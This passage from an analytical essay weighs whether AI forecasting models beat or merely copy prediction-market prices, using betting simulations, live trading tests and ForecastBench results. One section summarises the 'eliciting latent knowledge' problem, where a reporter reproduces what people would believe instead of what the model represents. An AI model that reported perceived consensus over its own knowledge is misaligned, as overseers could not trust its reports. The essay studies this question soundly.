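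The model's Brier score is about 0.007 better than the price's, because its small mistakes on 90 events matter less than its large correction on ten. But a trader who buys one contract on each event loses $1.50 on average, while one who stakes in proportion to the gap between the model and the price gains $0.81.

The Kelly rule can fail too. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, three outcomes have real chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market, but a Kelly bettor with these beliefs would get back only 72 cents per dollar on average. This loss is consistent with the Kelly identity, because the forecaster has a worse expected log score than the market. The log score heavily penalizes the forecaster for giving the most likely outcome 4% when the market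 gave it 10%.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can also profit. If an event has a 60% chance and the market price is 50%, a forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market, but earns 10 cents on average by buying one contract at a time. With Kelly stakes, the same forecaster would bet 80% of their wealth each time and typically lose about a quarter of their wealth per bet.

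Gu and colleagues also prove that, for a given scoring rule, their bets are essentially the only ones that always have a positive expected profit when the forecaster beats a liquid market on that rule. For a single yes-or-no event, this only requires betting on yes when the forecast is above the market price and on no when it is below. The size of the bets matters when there are more than two outcomes or many events.

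### Simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events by 18 models, counting versions with different prompts separately. The simulation used the market's buying and selling prices but assumed that no bet would move them. Six of the 18 versions made a statistically significant profit with stakes proportional to the disagreement, and five of those six were also significantly more accurate than the market. These are six of the 18, with returns as a percentage of the money spent:

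| Model | Part due to score gap | Part due to divergence | Return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 (27.4 to 50.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 (16.7 to 42.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 (14.4 to 41.4) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 (2.3 to 33.3) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt D | −23.8 | +23.6 | −0.2 (−4.6 to 4.4) |
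| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt A | −50.4 | +45.3 | −5.1 (−11.5 to 1.4) |

GPT-5.5 with prompt B made money despite scoring slightly worse than the market, which the theory allows. The same model broke even with prompt D, so its profit may be partly due to the choice of prompt or to luck. Returns from Kelly stakes were very unstable. Kelly staking lost essentially everything for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the two most profitable models in the table, and returned more than 1,200% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

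This is some of the best evidence that recent models can improve on market prices, but real traders would have earned less because large bets move prices, especially in markets with little trading, where models seem to add the most. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which benefits when people believe they can profit by trading there.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, used a cruder betting rule. It bet one dollar on every market, choosing the side with the higher expected payout according to the model's forecast. Every model received the same news and the current market prices. The 2025 results cover 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% of them about sports, and exclude forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolved.

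| Forecaster | Brier score | Average amount returned per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the market, but it lost about six cents per dollar bet. The 95% interval for its return was 90.1 to 98.5 cents per dollar, entirely below break-even.

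The market's own return of 89.9 cents on the dollar is a misleading benchmark. A forecaster who repeats the market price expects the same return from "yes" and "no", and the rule is to buy "yes" in a tie. The market's return therefore appears to be what someone would get by buying "yes" on every question. A forecaster who repeated the price but could decline to bet would have kept the whole dollar.

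Forcing a bet on every market also makes a model pay trading costs where its forecast barely differs from the price. Staking one dollar on each bet makes the average return depend heavily on a few long shots, since a dollar buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but barely one at 95 cents. These results show that the models couldn't profit under this rule, but a weighted average of their forecasts and the market price might still have been more accurate than the price alone.

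### Prediction Arena

*Prediction Arena* let models decide when and how much to bet. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model saw current prices and its own positions, could search the web, and chose whether to trade. It could put at most 15% of its account into any one market.

All six models lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 24%. Weather markets made up 71% to 97% of the positions each model held until the outcome was known, so the experiment mostly tested weather forecasting. Traders in those markets can consult the same public forecasts as the models.

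The same models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February, where they could choose from all markets instead of a fixed list. They lost 1.1% on average. *Prediction Arena* compares this with a 22.6% loss on Kalshi over the same weeks, but the returns it lists imply a Kalshi loss of about 11% between 15 February and 9 March. The Polymarket average also includes a model that never traded, and other small losses may simply mean that a model bet little.

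Results from a short run can be misleading. By 6 February, an early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct weather and financial predictions. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in a few hours, when several related positions lost money at once, and it finished down 20%. If the experiment had ended on 6 February, the gain would have looked like evidence that the model's forecasts added information.

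### Costs and profits that have nothing to do with forecasts

Trading costs alone could explain much of these losses. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, give Kalshi's fee for accepting an existing offer as

7% × price × (1 − price)

per contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. A trader who posts an offer and waits for somebody to accept it pays a quarter as much. In the Kelly example above, the full fee would cut growth from 2.0% to about 1.3% per bet.

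Traders also pay the *spread*, the gap between the buying and selling prices, which *Prediction Arena* puts at 2 to 5 cents in many markets. With a three-cent spread and two full fees, buying near 50 cents and then selling costs about 6.5 cents, or 13% of the stake. The models in *Prediction Arena* sold between 51% and 83% of their positions early, so they often paid these costs when selling as well as when buying. A model with useful forecasts could easily lose money because of them.

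Arora and Malpani's own test shows how trading volume can dominate a result. They replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 with three automated traders. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost 2.77%, while a program that placed random bets lost 0.13%. But the language model traded 25 times as many contracts, and it lost about 5 cents per contract, compared with about 6 cents for the random program.

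The third trader made 1.67% without forecasting the events. It bought when a price fell well below its recent average and sold when the price rose well above it, mostly by posting offers at the lower fee. Nearly all its profit came from one Bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence that the strategy works in general, but it shows that a trader can profit from price patterns alone.

Traders can also profit from mismatched prices. If "yes" costs 45 cents and "no" costs 52, buying both guarantees a profit of three cents before fees. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that traders took about $40 million out of Polymarket in a year through such arbitrage. Market makers earn the spread between the prices at which they offer to buy and sell. A fast trader can buy at an old price moments after news breaks.

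Speed and liquidity can also stop a good forecast from making money. In Gu and colleagues' 26-day live test of Gemini 3 on Kalshi, only 236 of 396 orders were filled. Simulations that assume every order fills avoid this problem. *Prediction Arena*'s newer group of models traded in such a simulation for only three days, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6% gain on Polymarket is almost no evidence of how good its forecasts are.

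In the live test, the agent turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80% after $26.31 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. About 40% of the profit came from the petroleum and executive-order markets described in the previous section. The agent also adjusted its positions as prices moved, so some of its profit came from selling to other traders before the outcome was known. Gu and colleagues show that this strategy requires predicting only the market's next price. A model could do that by predicting what traders will think, even if it has no more information about the event than they do.

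A researcher who wants to use profit as evidence should set the staking rule in advance, hold every bet until the question resolves, and report profit both before and after costs. Profit before costs is the better measure of added information, provided the bets are small enough to have been filled at the recorded prices.

### Profits reported by start-ups

The largest reported profits are founders' own claims. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes meeting one founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their company was beating the stock market by 25%.

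The first figure is mathematically possible. It is a 57,000-fold increase, which takes about 545 successive bets that each grow the account by 2%, or two or three bets a day for seven months. Very small accounts can grow this fast because their bets don't move prices. But once the account holds $2 million, a 20% stake is $400,000, far more than most markets can absorb. The founder said the AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and could not repeat the result.

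Survivorship bias is a serious problem for stories like these. People whose bots lost their first $35 have little reason to talk about it at a conference, and one company can try many strategies and describe only the one that worked. The problem is smaller for larger gains. If prices are fair, no betting strategy has better than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying its money 57,000 times, so it would normally take tens of thousands of attempts for one to succeed by luck alone. But a strategy can have up to an 80% chance of gaining 25%, so luck could easily explain the second story, as *Astral Codex Ten* acknowledges.

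Even if the Kalshi profit is real and wasn't luck, it may have come partly from speed, arbitrage or market-making. To count it as evidence of added information, researchers would need the full trading record, including failed accounts, and the forecast behind each trade.

### AI trading inside the market price

When models trade in a market, the price is no longer a purely human forecast, and a model can look redundant because its information is already in the price. Suppose people alone would price an event at 60%, a model forecasts 70%, and its trades push the price to 68%. A researcher who compares the model with this price will find a difference of only two points and little profit from further bets, even though the model's trades moved the price by eight points. A second model with similar forecasts will also seem to add almost nothing.

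There are signs that this has begun. The founder with the $2 million account said that people with similar AIs were now competing for the same trades. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public started letting customers' AI agents trade event contracts through Kalshi in September 2026. On Polymarket, Chepkova found that many of the most profitable accounts appeared to be automated. The blockchain-data firm Bitquery studied what hours Polymarket accounts traded and how long they paused between trades from September 2025 to August 2026, and found that a very small number of accounts did most of the trading.

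None of these findings measures how much language models' forecasts influence prices. Many automated traders probably run simple arbitrage or market-making programs that don't forecast events. Counting bots also misses people who ask a chatbot for a probability and place the bet themselves.

Researchers can't safely treat a 2026 market price as a human benchmark. A panel whose forecasts they collect privately, such as Metaculus's professionals, is a better choice, as long as its members don't consult models either.

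## What added information shows about independent judgement

Adding information to a market price is different from exercising independent judgement. A model whose forecast adds information can't merely have repeated the price, but it may have repeated another source. A model whose forecast adds none may have worked out the answer by itself and reached the same forecast as the traders.

### What a positive result rules out

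Let K stand for the other opinions a model could have picked up, such as prices on other markets or analysts' previews. The usual test asks whether the model's forecast M helps somebody who already has the crowd forecast C. Independence requires it to help somebody who has K as well:

P(Y = 1 | C, K, M) ≠ P(Y = 1 | C, K)

Suppose a thinly traded market gives an appeal a 50% chance of success, while several law professors have written that it will probably succeed, and such predictions are right 70% of the time. A model that reads their articles and forecasts 70% improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Its forecast adds a lot of information beyond the market price, but the model has done no legal analysis, and someone who had already read the articles would learn nothing from it.

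A researcher can partly check whether the model is passing on other people's views by using its search log. They can add the odds and explicit predictions the model retrieved to the log-odds regression as another term, alongside the price. If the model's coefficient g then falls to about zero, the model was probably repeating those views. The check misses opinions the model absorbed in training, and vaguely worded opinions are hard to turn into numbers. AIA's ensemble gain came from a regression that included only the price alongside the system's forecast, so it can't separate the system's own analysis from commentary in the news it read.

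Of the positive results, the one from Tiwari and colleagues is least open to this objection. Their models had no search and were not given the existing forecast, and each model's training data had to end at least 31 days before the forecast date. Unless some leakage went undetected, the models therefore can't have copied a more recent price or that week's commentary, though they may have drawn on older opinions.

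At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues told their model to start from the market price. They describe the method as eliciting "evidence-based revisions rather than independent forecasts". A clear gain from this method would show only that the model can use evidence to correct a price.

### Why a null result does not show repetition

Suppose traders and a model read the same inflation report and central bank statements, and both forecast a 93% probability. The model adds no information beyond the market price, and neither would another well-informed trader. A model that copied the 93% from the market would get the same result.

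On some questions, no forecaster has much information to add. Tiwari and colleagues included 95 questions based on Yahoo Finance data. A combination of standard statistical methods scored 0.242 on them, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Adding the language models improved the score by only 0.0003. Financial prices already reflect most public information, so even an excellent independent forecaster might have done no better.

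How much a null result reveals depends on how likely an independent forecaster was to pass the test. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a model is repeating the crowd forecast or forecasting independently, and a model that only repeats it passes 2.5% of the time by luck:

| Chance that an independent forecaster passes | Probability of repetition if the model fails | Probability of repetition if the model passes |
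|---|---|---|
| 20% (a busy market or few questions) | 55% | 11% |
| 80% (a quiet market and many questions) | 83% | 3% |

In the first row, failing the test barely changes the researcher's opinion. Passing is strong evidence in both rows, but only that the AI is not repeating this particular crowd forecast.

A null result for a model is more informative if another forecaster improves on the market price for the same questions. If a panel of superforecasters does so and the model doesn't, the price lacked some available information and the model missed it. Laboratory scientists call this kind of comparison a positive control.

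### Reporting the truth and reporting what people believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a similar ambiguity in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering.

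The researchers want to train another component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They use people's answers in simple cases as training examples. Two very different reporters could fit those examples. A *direct translator* bases its answer on what the prediction model has represented about the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

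The two reporters give the same answers in cases that people understand, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ only when people are fooled. If some training answers are wrong, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

A forecasting model can likewise estimate either what will happen or what people expect to happen. When the crowd has used the evidence well, both approaches produce the same number, so agreement with an efficient price is little evidence of which one the model used. Only questions that the crowd gets wrong can distinguish the two approaches.

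Forecasting has an advantage over the vault example because the answers come from events rather than from people, so a model that simulates the crowd is penalised for the crowd's mistakes. If an event's real probability is q, repeating the crowd's forecast C instead of answering q worsens the expected Brier score by (C − q)².

The penalty is usually small, though, averaging 0.0025 if the crowd typically misses by five points. Going from a constant 50% forecast to a crowd forecast that scores 0.10 improves the score by 0.15, or 60 times as much. Training a model for accuracy therefore rewards it far more for matching the crowd than for improving on it. Some training methods also use human forecasts directly. Halawi and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4 on its own successful forecasts but discarded any that were more than 15 points from the crowd's.

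The distinction also suggests another explanation for a null result. A model trained to stay close to the consensus could have useful evidence against it and still report the consensus. One simple check is to ask the model separately for its own probability and for its estimate of the market price. If the difference between the two answers helps predict outcomes, the model can distinguish its own forecast from the crowd's. If the answers are always the same, the model may be unable to distinguish them, or it may have learned to answer both questions the same way.

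### Good Judgment's suspicion and Mantic's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, suspects that the leading systems are mostly aggregating market prices. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, argues that other entrants have probably found the same shortcut as GPT-4.5, perhaps by looking up live prices when they submit.

*The copier line* gives it some support. Among the 30 highest-ranked ForecastBench entries, an anonymous system called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. But about half of the market questions had prices near 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often be that close too. Dominus warns that a forecast's closeness to the market price doesn't show how the system arrived at it.

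The suspicion is weaker for Cassi's system, because it beat the due-date price by 0.022. Unless that lead was luck, the system did more than copy the price. It could still have combined prices from several markets, and the combination may be more accurate than any single price. A researcher could test this by using the average of all available prices as the crowd forecast.

Toby Shevlane of Mantic, which sells AI forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the question, argues that regurgitation cannot predict new events. He is right that a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, so success in live tournaments must come from something else. But a model can regurgitate what people wrote beforehand about what they expected. GPT-4.5 predicted new events fairly accurately by copying prices. Shevlane's argument is therefore much stronger for questions on which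 nobody has published a forecast.

### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, this was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to stop the system from knowing the outcomes. The AI system matched the market.

Its written reasoning suggests why. It relied heavily on market trackers for the April 2026 meeting. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had also listed two market sources, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, as anchors for its "outside view". FedWatch converts futures prices into probabilities of a rate change. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

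The anchors are better evidence of repetition than the matching score, because an independent forecaster could also have tied with this market. A written rationale may not describe how a model produced its number, so rerunning the system with the trackers blocked would be a useful follow-up. Good human forecasters also normally start from a market price, as some of the superforecasters on ForecastBench did.

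The market left little room for improvement, since Kalshi's central forecast was right every time in a study of Federal Reserve decisions reported by Fortune (2026). The other forecasters in the study were wrong only in September 2024, when the Federal Reserve cut rates by half a percentage point, more than expected. The Financial Times backtest began with the next meeting, so it excluded the decision that had most divided forecasters. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the backtest could have covered only about 14 decisions by the time Good Judgment described it in July 2026.

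Superforecasters provide a positive control. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times finding that they were 30% more accurate on average than the futures market in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90%. This suggests that it was possible to improve on the market's forecast and that the AI system failed to do so.

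But the improvement may not have required new information. When the event happens, a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% scores 0. Someone who raised every strong favourite to 100% would have made the same gain in September 2025 without knowing anything about the Federal Reserve. A few correct forecasts of 100% can't show whether the superforecasters had better evidence or corrected an underconfident market.

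### Questions with no price to copy

The best evidence that AI systems can forecast well without copying the crowd comes from ForecastBench's dataset questions, which have no crowd price. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters by July on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions.

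Early rankings can change. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April. The Institute considers the early results robust, and 17 submissions are harder to dismiss than four, although several came from the same developers. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in the Institute's survey of forecasters, who said that with enough evaluations "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

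The larger objection is that these questions reward looking up base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The Institute itself says that language models may be uniquely well suited to this. Bastani and colleagues give some examples of the questions:

- Will there be more riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period than the recent 30-day average?
- Will the swimmer Summer McIntosh still hold a particular world record in a month's time?
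- Will the Cleveland Federal Reserve's measure of 30-year expected inflation be higher in a year?

For the riots question, a forecaster can count how many past 30-day periods exceeded the average. If a few violent months pull the average up, most months will fall below it, and the answer is probably "no". A world record is unlikely to be broken in any given month, though it helps to check whether a major competition is coming up. The prompt supplies the current value of each series. The inflation question is a less clear test of independence because the measure is itself an estimate of what people expect.

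The comparison with people was also uneven. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time limits. The question types and data sources were new to them, while AI developers can now study both in advance.

Tiwari and colleagues provide a partial test of whether models do more than look up base rates. For 520 questions of this type, they built a forecast from standard statistical methods, which extrapolate each series from its own past. They then added their four language models. These are the Brier scores:

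| Source of the data | Questions | Statistical forecast | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRED (economic data) | 214 | 0.168 | 0.160 |
| ACLED (conflict) | 72 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Weather | 78 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.242 | 0.241 |

If the language models had only extrapolated from past data, they should have added little to methods built to do that. Adding them improved the overall score by 0.0047, and about 70% of the gain came from the economic questions, the only group with a clear improvement. The models may have used information about the economy that a single data series doesn't contain, such as that a central bank had begun to cut rates. But economists publish forecasts of many of these series, so the models could also have learned what economists expected. Some of the gain could also have come from averaging more forecasts,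 which reduces noise.

These four models are much weaker than the systems that lead ForecastBench, and they couldn't search. Running the same test on the leading systems would be more informative, especially against specialist forecasts. Good Judgment notes that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models do that. It says it would be "a genuine story" if AI systems beat those models.

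Base-rate lookup probably explains a good part of the parity on dataset questions, but it is still forecasting from evidence rather than repeating a crowd. De Neufville argues that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think. In his view, people rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed research. For example, Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

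The dataset results therefore show that AI systems can match strong human forecasters without a market price to copy. They don't show how well these systems would forecast an unprecedented event, which has no obvious base rate.

### Removing commentary but keeping the facts

A more direct test would give a model the facts about an event without anyone's expectations. For a Federal Reserve decision, researchers could give the model only official economic data and the central bank's own documents in one run, only market odds and analysts' previews in another, and everything in a third. A model that does as well with the facts alone as with everything doesn't need other people's forecasts, while one that does well only when it has the odds and previews is mostly repeating them.

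The two kinds of material overlap. Central bankers often signal their decisions in advance, and bond yields are both data and a summary of what investors expect. The AIA researchers and Murphy ran only part of this test, because they withheld market prices from the prompt but left commentary in the news their systems could read.

A researcher could also edit the commentary so that most analysts expect no change instead of a cut, while keeping the economic data the same. The model's forecast should move somewhat, because expert opinion is evidence. If it moves nearly all the way to the analysts' new view, the model is giving the data little weight. This version doesn't require known outcomes, so researchers could run it on thousands of questions in a day.

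### Questions nobody has forecast

Researchers have done more with questions that have no public forecast. These include the dataset questions, the tournament questions without a crowd estimate in Murphy's test, and the questions in Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals, whose forecasts the bots can't see. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the professionals had won every quarterly competition "by a large margin". The professionals' lead over the ten best bots was very small in the spring and summer rounds of 2026.

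Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing by 12.08 points per question in the summer round. This is weak evidence that copying odds from the web is not enough to match the professionals, because many of the bots may have searched badly or not at all.

Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular party won an election, are another source of new problems because markets rarely price such combinations. Alexander reports that in tests about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Reliance on published forecasts would explain this result, but the systems also seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question was. The Institute is preparing a new benchmark.

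It is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it many times. This would also suit a test of independence, because nobody has published odds on a particular saved game. Researchers can also use the replays to estimate the real probability of an event. If it happens in 30 of 100 replays, its chance is about 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. They can then compare a forecast with that figure instead of a single outcome.

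### Events that defied expectations

A model that simulates the crowd should go wrong when the crowd does. Testing this only on famous surprises is unfair because the events were chosen by their outcomes. Suppose every event on the list was priced at 10% and happened. The price gets a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 without knowing anything about the events. A fair test also includes the events priced at 10% that didn't happen.

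One solution is to choose the moments before the outcomes are known. A researcher could take every case in which a price moves by more than 20 points in a day, record whether the model follows, and score both forecasts later. This might reveal cases like one that Good Judgment describes from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures traders swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The company's superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers would have followed the swing. That is plausible, but the company selected this single episode afterwards, and it didn't involve an AI system.

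People and AI systems have made the same mistake in forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI solved one within months.

The shared error could arise because AI forecasters repeat human expectations, or because both groups extrapolate independently from the same history and miss the same acceleration. Some experts Alexander mentions also doubt that forecasts about AI are unusually bad. Giving the models the record of past results without anyone's predictions would help to separate copying from independent extrapolation. If their forecasts rose well above the human ones, the commentary had been lowering them. If the forecasts stayed just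 as low, the models would have made the mistake independently.
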